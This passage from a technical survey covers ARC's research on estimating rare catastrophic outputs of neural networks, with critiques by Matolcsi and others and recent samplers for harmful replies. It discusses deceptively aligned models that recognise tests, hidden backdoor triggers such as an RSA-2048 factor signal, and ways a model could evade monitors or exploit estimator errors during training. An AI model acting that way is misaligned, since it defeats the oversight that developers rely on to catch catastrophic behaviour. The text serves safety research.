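where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $z$ is a standard Gaussian. For the ReLU this is $1/\pi \approx 0.32$, and it climbs toward 1 with depth, so a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output on every input. For functions that average 0, such as tanh or a suitably shifted ReLU, it is 0, and the correlations between different inputs die away.

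The conjecture is about tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and the property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As printed, this property doesn't seem to be rare. Each output entry is negative with probability 1/2, so each of the $2^n$ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, and the expected number of such inputs is 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property, and a verifier that accepted all of them could not also reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the output entries would make the property rare, because the expected number of such inputs would rise to $2^{n/2}$.

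Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. Their near-independence result is weaker than the one for circuits, because the remaining dependence shrinks only polynomially as the network gets wider.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, thinks good low-probability estimation may be impossible. He gives several reasons to expect failure, but no theorem, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a series of posts that ARC recommends.

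He asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how to add up their probabilities. The estimate for a hash covers about $2^{256}$ inputs without listing any of them, but a story is much less random than a hash. Treating the last five words as random draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $3 \times 10^{-24}$. Because each word of a sentence makes the next one far more likely, the true probability could be higher by many orders of magnitude, and an estimator would have to capture how the model writes.

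According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model "knows". He says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what this means for such a case.

He also doubts Gowers's principle, and his best example is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. If pairs of rows were independent, the expected number of such tables of size 100 would be about $10^{-2{,}400}$, yet mathematicians know how to build one. Most believe the conjecture, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple reason for it to be true. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that a simple reason is still undiscovered. One such example can't refute the principle, since people may not have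 found the reason yet, but this also makes the principle hard to test.

A third objection is that some of the relevant facts aren't in the network. For example, a model might misbehave only on prompts that are all of extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. People who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, so an estimate that assumes independence would be too low, but the model's weights might not reflect that correlation. ARC proposes generating the prompts with a second network, so that any such correlation is in weights available to the estimator. Matolcsi's worry then applies to the second network, because it learned from real data full of facts that have no deeper explanation inside the network.

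Deliberately hidden triggers are the hardest case. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random number of the right length is one of the two factors with probability of about $10^{-308}$. Even a perfect estimator would give roughly that probability of misbehavior, and training the model to lower it would probably leave the trigger in place. The estimate would be correct for the inputs tested, but it wouldn't help predict how the AI behaves once someone factors the number. ARC hopes to allow input distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "the correct factors of RSA-2048", and to estimate the probability of misbehavior on those. Matolcsi knows of no worked-out proposal for this.

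ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that much of what is now central to ARC's work came after his posts. But the newer results are mostly for random problems, while these objections concern trained or deliberately designed networks.

Dunbar and Aaronson cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues that uses cryptography to plant hidden triggers, or backdoors, that no efficient test can detect. If no efficient program can tell a network with a backdoor from a clean one, no efficient estimator given only the weights can reliably assign them different probabilities. When the true probabilities differ, such an estimator must be wrong about at least one of the two networks.

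ARC plans to respond by building the advice during training. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC admitted that it had no simple intuitive argument for why finding explanations should be feasible, and called this a natural candidate for the main technical risk. If the trigger entered during training, an algorithm that recorded every step might have the information needed to explain it, but a company that received only the finished weights would not have that information.

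## From single tokens to realistic behaviors

The behaviors that developers worry about are very different from the benchmark's targets. A large model, sampled with some randomness, can write a harmful answer hundreds of tokens long in reply to ordinary text. Someone also has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Wu and Hilton say the main limitations of their setup are independent input tokens and single-token outputs at temperature 0. They also use models with at most four layers and define each event by a token rather than by a judgment about the output.

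### Which methods break

ITGIS relies most on independent input tokens because it raises the probability of each token separately. On ordinary text, it would string together individually helpful words into text that nobody would write. If another language model generates the inputs, that model would give such text almost no probability, so the importance weights would be close to 0. MHIS could still work, but it would have to rerun the generator after every proposed swap, and it would reject most swaps because they break the sentence. The extrapolation methods need only sampled inputs, so they can use natural text unchanged.

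QLD depends most on the output being a single token. It can count 4.3 billion combinations quickly because the last-layer activations that produce the target form a convex region. For one exact reply of several tokens, a tester can feed the reply to the model, record the final activation at each position, and require the correct token to have the highest logit at every position. The region is still convex because these conditions again define an intersection of half-spaces. But a 100-token reply gives 51,200 coordinates, and 65,536 samples are too few to estimate their covariances well.

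A bigger problem is that "a harmful answer" covers a vast number of replies. Each has its own convex region, and the union of those regions generally isn't convex. With ten target tokens, a tester could run QLD ten times and add the results, but nobody can list every harmful answer.

Raising the temperature above 0 makes the one-token problem easier for naive sampling, because each run gives the exact probability of the target token, which may be tiny but is never 0. At temperature 1, a target whose logit is 15 below the top has a probability of at most $e^{-15} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$. QLD's shortcut would no longer work, because each combination would contribute a different amount instead of counting as a hit or a miss. Long replies have too many bad versions to add up all their probabilities exactly, so the tester has to sample outputs as well as inputs.

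All of the methods can still be applied to models with more layers, but the added layers probably make ITGIS's linear scores less accurate. They also make the estimates harder to check. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 1,500 times as much arithmetic per input as the benchmark's 2-layer model, which is one reason studies of larger models have mostly relied on far fewer reference runs than the benchmark's 4.29 billion.

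Without a target token, ITGIS and MHIS have no gradient to follow, because "harmful" has no logit in the model under test.

### A second model as judge

A second model can judge the first model's output, as GPT-4 does in the buggy-code example, so that the event occurs when the judge answers "YES". If both models run at temperature 0, the pair acts as one larger model with a single-token output, and the definition of low-probability estimation applies unchanged. The target logit is the judge's logit for "YES". But gradients can't flow from that logit back to the input, because the first model's reply is made by choosing discrete tokens.

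The event is now "the judge says YES", which is not quite the behavior itself. Let $p$ be the true rate of bad replies, $m$ the share of them that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags. The judge then flags replies at the rate

$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Missing half of the bad replies only halves the estimate, but false alarms can swamp it. For $p = 10^{-8}$ and a judge that misses nothing:

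| False-alarm rate $f$ | Rate of flagged replies | Share of flagged replies that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.01% |
| $10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1% |
| $10^{-8}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 50% |
| $10^{-9}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 91% |

If a behavior's true probability is $10^{-8}$ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, even a perfect estimator would return about $10^{-4}$, which is 10,000 times too high. Keeping the error to 10% requires a false-alarm rate of $10^{-9}$. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion harmless replies, labeled by a more reliable method, with no false alarms. A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If it repeats 10% of the first judge's false alarms, the combined rate falls to $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-8}$ for two judges that each have a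 false-alarm rate of $10^{-4}$ and make independent mistakes.

Importance sampling is a partial remedy because it produces replies, so people can read the flagged ones and drop the false alarms before adding up the weights. But if the tester tuned the sampling toward what the judge flags, most of the flagged replies may be false alarms. In the first row of the table, even an ideal importance distribution for the judge's event would yield only one bad reply in 10,000. Extrapolation produces only a number, so a tester can't correct it this way.

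### Sampling replies from a steered model

Most of the 2026 work on full replies fixes one prompt $x$ and estimates $Q(x)$, the probability that a sampled reply to it is bad. The importance distribution must then be over replies, so it is a language model.

Angell and colleagues make this second model by steering the first. They find a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set. They then shift the model's activations along this direction as it generates text, which makes the rare behavior more common. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shift.

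The original and steered models both give an exact probability for every token, so the weight of a reply is easy to compute. It is the product of each token's original probability divided by its steered probability. Small differences add up over a long reply. If the steered model diverged from the ideal importance distribution by 0.1 per token, the total divergence over a 200-token reply would be 20. By the $e^D$ rule for importance sampling, the estimate would then need about $e^{20}$, or 490 million, samples.

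Two adjustments keep the steered model closer to the original:

- Mixing: each token comes from a blend of the two models' probabilities, with a share $\alpha$ for the original. No single token can then contribute a factor above $1/\alpha$ to the weight.
- Switching: the steered model writes only the first $t$ tokens, and the original model writes the rest. The later tokens cancel out of the weight.

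Switching helps when the opening of a reply largely determines whether the reply will be harmful. In the example above, switching after 20 tokens would reduce the divergence from 20 to about 2, and the number of samples needed from 490 million to about 7.

Angell and colleagues choose $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $t$ with a standard technique called the cross-entropy method. They sample replies under many random settings, then pick the setting $\phi$ that minimizes

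$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,h_i \log q_\phi(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is a sampled reply, $w_i$ is its importance weight, and $h_i$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Only harmful replies count, and those that the original model is more likely to write count for more. The result is the available setting closest to the ideal importance distribution. They tune on 10% of the requests and use the same setting for all of them.

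They tested the method on five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4. The event was a harmful reply to one of 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, as scored by the benchmark's judge. They report that the method matches the estimates from naive sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

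The evidence is weakest for the lowest probabilities. The reference for each request comes from counting hits in 10,000 replies, so a probability of $10^{-4}$ gives one expected hit and a 37% chance of none. Even ten hits, a measured rate of $10^{-3}$, leave a 95% interval from about $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$. Angell and colleagues exclude requests with no hits, which biases the references upward. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference is at least ten times too high.

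Some of the estimates are far too small to check by sampling. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$, but finding no harmful replies in 10,000 samples would show only that the probability is below $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The estimate includes only the kinds of harmful reply that the steered model happened to write, so it could be far too low if the original model tends to fail in some other way.

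Angell and colleagues also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or make up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two. They used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. They acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system might evade them, but give no error rate.

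### Continuing the promising replies

Liu and colleagues use internal representations to decide which unfinished replies to continue. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, starts $N$ replies with a weight of $1/N$ each. At regular intervals, it sorts the unfinished replies into groups and gives each group about the same number of places in the next stage. It fills each group's places with copies of that group's replies, chosen at random in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

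Suppose six of eight unfinished replies look ordinary and two look promising. The method gives each group four places. The ordinary group's total weight of 6/8 becomes 3/16 per copy, and the promising group's 2/8 becomes 1/16 per copy. There are now twice as many promising replies, each with half the weight. After several such rounds, a reply that shows the behavior can have a weight far below $1/N$, so the method can return positive estimates that are too small for naive sampling with $N$ replies to produce.

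Ideally, each group would contain replies with the same chance of eventually showing the behavior. Nobody knows those chances, so Liu and colleagues group replies at the early checkpoints by the similarity of their hidden representations (activations inside the model). Later, they switch to scores from the classifier that will also score the final reply. They don't use it earlier because a few opening words contain little for it to detect. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, so the grouping affects only the method's efficiency.

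Their main experiment used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it continues a given opening with toxic text. The reference probability was $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, and each run had a budget of 14,336 samples:

| What determines the groups | Standard deviation of single runs | Efficiency relative to naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | $7.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.18 |
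| Classifier score throughout | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.38 |
| Layer 3 representation of the latest token, then score | $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.01 |
| Average layer 4 representation of all tokens, then score | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.16 |

The internal representations helped, since without them the method did worse than naive sampling. But the best version was only about twice as efficient as naive sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimates was larger than the probability being estimated.

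Liu and colleagues emphasize that their best versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference, but agreement that close was mostly luck. Those figures are for averages over dozens of runs, and an average of 40 such runs still has a standard error of about 25%. The reference is also uncertain, because its rate of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ is based on only 13 hits in 1,048,576 samples.

They also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. Its estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, so by the same formula it was about 0.6 times as efficient as naive sampling. This conflicts with the reported 10-fold to 20-fold saving, but the model, the event and the tuning were all different.

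The experiments on larger models used 1,024 samples per run to estimate the probability of harmful replies to StrongREJECT requests, and checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples. The three main examples, all for Llama-3.1-8B, have reference probabilities between $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ and $3.8 \times 10^{-2}$, so these replies aren't very rare. At $2.6 \times 10^{-2}$, naive sampling with the same number of samples would find about 27 harmful replies, and its estimates would vary about as much as Weighted Ensemble's. At $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$, Weighted Ensemble appears to be about five times as efficient as naive sampling, though five runs are too few to measure this well.

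Weighted Ensemble samples can remain useful when the definition of a judge-defined event changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted, the reference probability rose from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. They rescored the stories they had already generated, and Weighted Ensemble's estimates were within about 2% of the new value when internal representations had guided the early grouping. Samples from two methods tuned to the original event, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low. A developer who corrects a faulty judge could therefore reuse old Weighted Ensemble samples, but might need to replace samples from a steered model.

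### Other estimators for full replies

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a random walk over replies that doesn't use the model's internals. Each step cuts the current reply at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each reply $y$ in proportion to $p(y)\,e^{-\lambda s(y)}$, which favors replies with extreme values of a score $s(y)$. Walks with different values of $\lambda$ cover different ranges of the score, and a method from computational chemistry combines them into one set of probabilities. The experiments used an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model, and the rare events were unusually hard-to-read stories and stories with an extreme overall probability.

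*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that this walk found no hits on events with verified probabilities below about $10^{-5}$, and suggests that this is because small edits rarely lead from one kind of output to a very different one. Iterative unalignment instead builds the importance distribution by training a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It adjusts the penalty during training to keep the importance weights stable.

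Training requires a differentiable stand-in for the event but no examples of it, an advantage over Angell and colleagues' method, which can't be tuned without harmful replies. The tests covered more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. When the event was a given token appearing in the output, with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for a typical event with probability below $10^{-7}$ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

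These are the rarest full-reply events that any study in this group has checked against independent references. But the 800-fold figure is for an event that a computer can check exactly. The token's own probability is also an obvious differentiable stand-in for that event, while a harmful plan has no equally obvious stand-in.

Pernice and Aranguri, in a 2026 forum post, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from a less safe variant of it. They blend the two models' logits, with weight $\alpha$ on the original and $1-\alpha$ on the variant, and measure the blend's compliance rate at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly as $\alpha$ increased, so they extend the line to $\alpha = 1$, the original model. If the rate were 30% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7, the estimate for the original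 would be $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

The line isn't guaranteed to stay straight. For any single fixed reply, the curve can only bend downward, so a straight line would overestimate its probability. But different replies can make up most of the total probability at different values of $\alpha$, which bends the curve for the total upward. Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an empirical finding that may fail elsewhere.

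The 30-fold saving they claim is for sorting prompts, not measuring probabilities. They took requests that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 replies and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Their score was the chance that a request from the group with at least one compliance receives a higher estimate than a request from the group with none. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave this score unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

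### Rare triggers in the input

For a fixed prompt, these methods remove several of the benchmark's restrictions. They handle long replies, temperatures above 0, models with billions of parameters and events that a judge defines, but they haven't done all of this at very low probabilities. For judged behaviors, the reference probabilities go down only to about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, and only simpler events have ones near $10^{-9}$.

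These samplers also use the model's internals differently from QLD. Steering and hidden representations help them find examples of the behavior, but the estimate still comes from weighting the examples they find, so it is 0 if they find none. Logit blending avoids this problem for the original model, but only by using another model in which the behavior is common.

Length remains a problem for importance sampling. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their estimator to models that reason before answering and to multi-turn conversations, but they haven't tested either extension. The importance weight would have to include every reasoning token and every turn. Even at a divergence of 0.01 per token, 5,000 tokens give a total divergence of 50, so the estimator would need about $e^{50} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$ samples.

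The largest gap concerns the input. Fixing the prompt avoids the need for a formula for natural text, but it can't reveal a rare trigger. For example, if a phrase appeared in one prompt in 100 million and always led to a harmful answer, the overall rate of harmful answers would be $10^{-8}$, all from prompts the tester never tried.

Angell and colleagues take a step toward varying the input by having another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases mostly kept the meaning and used no jailbreak tricks, but rewording alone could change $Q(x)$ by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering harmfully was $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request and $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ for a paraphrase of it.

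They then used 30% of these 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts has $Q(x)$ at or below a threshold $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions were close, but the test was easy, since a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both parts. A sample of about 2,300 prompts also provides very little information about a kind of prompt that occurs once in a million, let alone once in 100 million.

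A second language model could write the prompts, as Wu and Hilton suggest for moving beyond independent tokens. The prompt and reply would then form one long text with a known probability, and importance sampling could cover both. But with 1,000 samples, the importance distribution would have to make the trigger phrase about 100,000 times more common to produce it once on average. Steering is unlikely to do that if the phrase looks harmless and the tester has no examples of it. Weighted Ensemble could reach the phrase gradually, but only if the model's internal state changes detectably when part of the phrase has appeared.

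Angell and colleagues also propose combining their estimates for single prompts with methods that search over inputs, like Wu and Hilton's. An MHIS walk could look for prompts with a high $Q(x)$ instead of a high target logit. At the benchmark's settings, it would visit 98,304 prompts, which would require about 49 million replies for one behavior if each estimate of $Q(x)$ used 500. The walk can also only work if prompts near the trigger are slightly more dangerous than ordinary ones. If the model responds only to the exact phrase, the estimates would not guide the walk toward it.

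## The case for this research as an alignment strategy, and the objections

ARC studies rare outputs mainly because a dangerous model might pass every test and differ from a safe one only in a slightly higher probability of doing something catastrophic. A good enough estimate of that probability could reveal the danger before anyone had seen the model do such a thing.

### The argument from deceptive alignment

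The argument starts from the possibility that training will produce a model with harmful aims that behaves well while it seems to be in training. Hilton gives the example of a model that works out the current year from each input. It does exactly what its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but an intelligent model would probably notice other details that didn't fit, such as the president's name, and conclude that it was being tested.

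ARC claims only that such a model could arise and that ordinary tests could miss it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a similar doubt in an analysis of developers' alignment assessments. The author was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model developed about a year after the analysis.

A harmful model might not need to recognize a test to pass it. ARC points out that it could act catastrophically at random, with a fixed low probability. If that probability were $10^{-8}$ per input, a test of ten million inputs would have about a 90% chance of missing the behavior, but a model answering a billion queries a day would produce it about ten times daily.

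The next step is to choose an input distribution wide enough to include the trigger. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers can't predict. Suppose an article from 2032 convinces the model only if six details are right, and the testers pick each detail at random from 100 options that include the right one. One article in $10^{12}$ will be convincing. The testers will almost certainly never draw one, but the probability of drawing one is still well defined. ARC describes red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, in the same way. A red team's procedure for writing prompts is an input distribution, so a team that has found nothing can still ask how likely its procedure was to succeed.

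ARC then argues that this probability would be far lower for a harmless model, because catastrophic actions are too complex to produce by accident. A crude estimate could therefore be enough to tell the two models apart. If the deceptive model's probability is $10^{-12}$ and the harmless model's is $10^{-40}$, the estimates can be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction without overlapping.

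Hilton imagines an algorithm that could make such an estimate without an input that triggers the bad output. It finds three neurons that each detect a different clue, and determines from the later layers that the model produces the bad output when all three fire. It then assigns some probability to all three firing together, unless it finds a reason why they can't.

Finally, developers could use the estimate to choose between models or to train one. In ARC's 2025 scheme, one process adjusts the input distribution to raise the probability of catastrophe while another adjusts the model to lower it. By 2026, ARC was proposing to replace the whole training loss with an estimate computed from the weights. An event with a very high loss would then affect training even if it never appeared in a sample. Training might use some of the model's capacity to avoid that event, making the model slightly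 worse elsewhere.

### Why ARC prefers methods that scored worse

Importance sampling won Wu and Hilton's comparison, but ARC argues that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behavior and train on them. The gradient shows why. Let $c_\theta(x)$ be a smooth version of the hit-or-miss test for a model with weights $\theta$, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be samples from the importance distribution $q$. Then

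$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_\theta(x_i), \qquad \nabla_\theta \hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(x_i).$$

Each term in the gradient is an ordinary training step on one sampled input, scaled by that input's importance weight. If none of the samples comes close to triggering the behavior, every term is close to 0 and training barely changes the model. A red team has the same problem if it can't write an input that would trigger the behavior, such as a convincing article from 2032.

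An extrapolated estimate can change even if the target output has never appeared. In the earlier example of Gaussian Logit Difference, the logit gap had a mean of $-12$ and the estimate was $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Training that moved the mean to $-14.4$, with the same spread, would lower the estimate to about $10^{-9}$.

ARC acknowledges that latent adversarial training also works without triggering inputs. It searches for changes to a model's activations that would cause bad output, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Activation extrapolation therefore needs another advantage over such simpler alternatives, either better estimates or better training.

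### Specifying the catastrophe

An estimator needs a formal test for the event, and nobody has a reliable test for "this action would cause a catastrophe". ARC reserves the word "catastrophe" for things that must never happen even once, such as destroying all life on Earth, and doesn't apply it to a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine a stronger model's proposed actions. The weaker model would get more time and could run its own experiments. It could also question the stronger model about each part of its plan and look for inconsistencies. It would treat anything it didn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

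That last precaution could hide the difference between a harmless model and a deceptive one. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, the harmless model's estimate rises to $10^{-9}$ and the deceptive model's to $1.001 \times 10^{-9}$. No realistic estimator could distinguish these. ARC acknowledges the problem, which gets worse as the distribution gets wider. Randomizing more details makes the distribution more likely to include the trigger, but it also lowers the trigger's probability, so the detector has to make even fewer mistakes.

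Missed catastrophes are usually a less serious problem. In a discussion of ARC's post, ARC's side replied that a one-in-a-million chance of recognizing any particular catastrophe would be enough. In the example, this lowers the deceptive model's probability to $10^{-18}$, still far above $10^{-40}$. But if the detector can never recognize a certain kind of catastrophe, and the stronger model knows this, even a perfect estimate will reveal nothing.

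ARC replies that it is more likely to fail at estimation than at finding a definition worth using, so it has put little work into detectors. It hopes eventually to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the model chose because they would look harmless. ARC calls this problem mechanistic anomaly detection, and it is also unsolved.

### Writing a distribution that contains the trigger

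At Hilton's talk, an audience member asked how anyone could write a distribution that includes a trigger nobody can predict. Choosing every token uniformly at random would include all possible triggers, but with the benchmark's vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, any particular 33-token prompt would have a probability of about $10^{-155}$, and nearly all the other prompts would be gibberish. ARC also suggests adding noise to training inputs or having other AI systems modify them.

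Matolcsi considers it very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic. Hilton's proposal requires only some of the samples to be realistic enough that the model treats them as real. The others still matter because they give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

Hilton also replies that any form of adversarial training requires coming up with plausible situations. This is fair when the alternative is red-teaming, because randomizing a name is easier than guessing it. But randomizing doesn't help when the testers fail to think of a detail. If the model also checks a seventh detail, which the testers always get wrong, the probability of catastrophe on their distribution is 0, and even a perfect estimator will return 0.

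ARC accepts that a deceptive model might know of a future input that its testers can't produce, as in the RSA-2048 example. It answers that the estimate should draw on whatever the model knows about the inputs it will meet. Matolcsi objects that if this means extracting the model's belief about how likely its signal is, ARC is back to the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows when it may not report it honestly. He doesn't see how passing distributions through a network would help, because the belief would be in the model's planning on a single occasion.

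ARC agrees that the two problems are closely related, but thinks estimation might help with the older one. It imagines an AI system guarding a diamond that a thief could steal while making the sensors show it still in place. A detector might catch such tampering only once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate and lower even that tiny probability, the system might learn to protect its sensors without having seen a sophisticated attack.

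### Defaults that hide the danger

ARC gives an example of how an estimator that presumes independence could miss a connection inside a network. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the answer. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that models one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin flips and estimate the probability of a 1 as 1/2.

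A commenter on ARC's post described a more dangerous case, in which a model makes several consistency checks before acting on a signal, and all of them succeed together if the signal is genuine. Suppose there are ten checks, and each succeeds only on the one input in $10^{12}$ that contains the signal. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives $10^{-120}$, but the true probability is $10^{-12}$. The deceptive model would then look safer than the harmless one at $10^{-40}$. ARC's claim that crude estimates are enough therefore holds only if the estimator finds the most important connections.

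Missed connections can also make an estimate too high. The same commenter imagined a model that will invent fake bioweapon instructions for a novel but never gives real ones. Unless the estimator captures how the model distinguishes the two, it will overestimate the probability of real instructions.

ARC responds that modeling one layer at a time is fundamentally flawed, and that an estimator has to consider all the layers together. In the example, it should detect that both layers depend on the same value and count one coin flip instead of two. The commenter worried that tracking correlations between every pair of layers could take as much computation as training the model, or more. ARC hopes to track only the correlations that training selected and to treat the rest as random.

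The commenter still thought success unlikely. They argued that the estimates would have to be very good, which requires understanding the input, but ARC wants a fixed algorithm to produce them without the flexible intelligence of a person or a language model. Someone replying from ARC's side agreed that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped", but said ARC had other hopes if this approach failed.

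### Training against the estimate

Even an accurate estimator may become inaccurate once developers train a model to lower the estimate. Matolcsi warns that this training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors instead of making the model safer.

This can easily happen with the Gaussian estimate. If one input in a million contains a trigger phrase, training could lower the estimate to about $10^{-9}$, as above, while the phrase still produces the target and the true probability stays at $10^{-6}$ or more. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because lowering the target's logit on ordinary inputs is an easier way to reduce the estimate than removing a trigger that never appeared in the sample.

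The detector has to withstand the same pressure, because a model can also lower the estimate by learning to cause catastrophes that the detector doesn't recognize. ARC's side conceded in its reply that the detector would have to be reasonably robust.

Another possible defense is to use proven bounds instead of best guesses. Researchers on certified robustness already calculate guaranteed ranges for a network's output when its input changes slightly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect to prove useful bounds for large networks, because the guaranteed ranges widen quickly from layer to layer. Its researchers acknowledge that it is hard to know whether best guesses are reasonable, especially after training against them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview from ARC, lists an adversarially robust estimator among the things the plan needs, but ARC has not yet built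 one for trained networks.

Another objection, from Matolcsi, is that a probability as small as the one in the RSA-2048 example would be lost in the noise of training. Developers could respond by training on $\ln \hat P$ instead of $\hat P$. The gradient of $\ln \hat P$ is $\nabla_\theta \hat P / \hat P$, so halving a probability of $10^{-12}$ lowers the loss as much as halving one of $10^{-2}$. But if the detector's false alarms contribute $10^{-9}$ to the estimate, a trigger with a probability of $10^{-12}$ contributes only about a thousandth of the total. Training would then mostly teach the model to avoid false alarms.

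Matolcsi sees some promise in training against an estimate. A developer who only wants to reduce risk doesn't need the estimate to be a true probability, as long as lowering it usually makes the model safer. A guarantee against the worst case would require much more.

### The 2024 paper as a negative result

Matolcsi likes the 2024 paper but says it "ultimately presents a negative result" for ARC's methods, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) performed worse than importance sampling.

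Hilton doesn't dispute the result. He said in 2025 that ARC had turned to simpler networks to look for better algorithms, and that the methods it hopes to develop would use the intermediate layers much more than QLD does.

This makes the paper a weak test of ARC's larger plan, so its results are little evidence for or against the plan. Neither the paper nor Parulekar and Liu's later comparison tested what the deceptive-alignment argument requires, because the benchmark included no deceptive models.

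### Whether simpler methods would do more good

Matolcsi thinks empirical research on training against rare failures could be fairly useful with far simpler tools than ARC envisions. Two candidates are latent adversarial training and the steered sampling of Angell and colleagues. Steered sampling needs examples of harmful replies, however, so it wouldn't reveal a well-hidden trigger.

Developers could also skip the estimate and have a weaker model check every output while the strong model is in use. A commenter on ARC's post argued that if the detector needs little enough compute to run in a single pass, this would solve most of the problems that tail-risk estimation is meant to solve. ARC replies that monitoring doesn't produce a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In some situations, blocking an action might be disastrous, so the developer would need a safe model from the start.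 In its main example, ARC also assumes that a thorough detector would take too much compute to run on every output.

This reply is strongest for systems that have to act quickly and can't safely stop. Monitoring looks like a serious alternative for a coding assistant that can wait for review or refuse a task, although both approaches would fail if the detector couldn't recognize the catastrophe.

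### From random networks to frontier models

ARC's best results are for random networks, and it says it is a long way from training frontier models this way. It compares its progress to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder and has not shown to work for a full network.

The explanation can't be much larger than the network, so it has to leave things out, and deciding what to include is itself a problem. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a skeptic points out that the explanation would have to reliably cover scheming, which doesn't improve the model's performance, while omitting many other things that don't improve it either. Ordinary training has no such requirement, so its success is weak evidence that a parallel process could find the right explanation.

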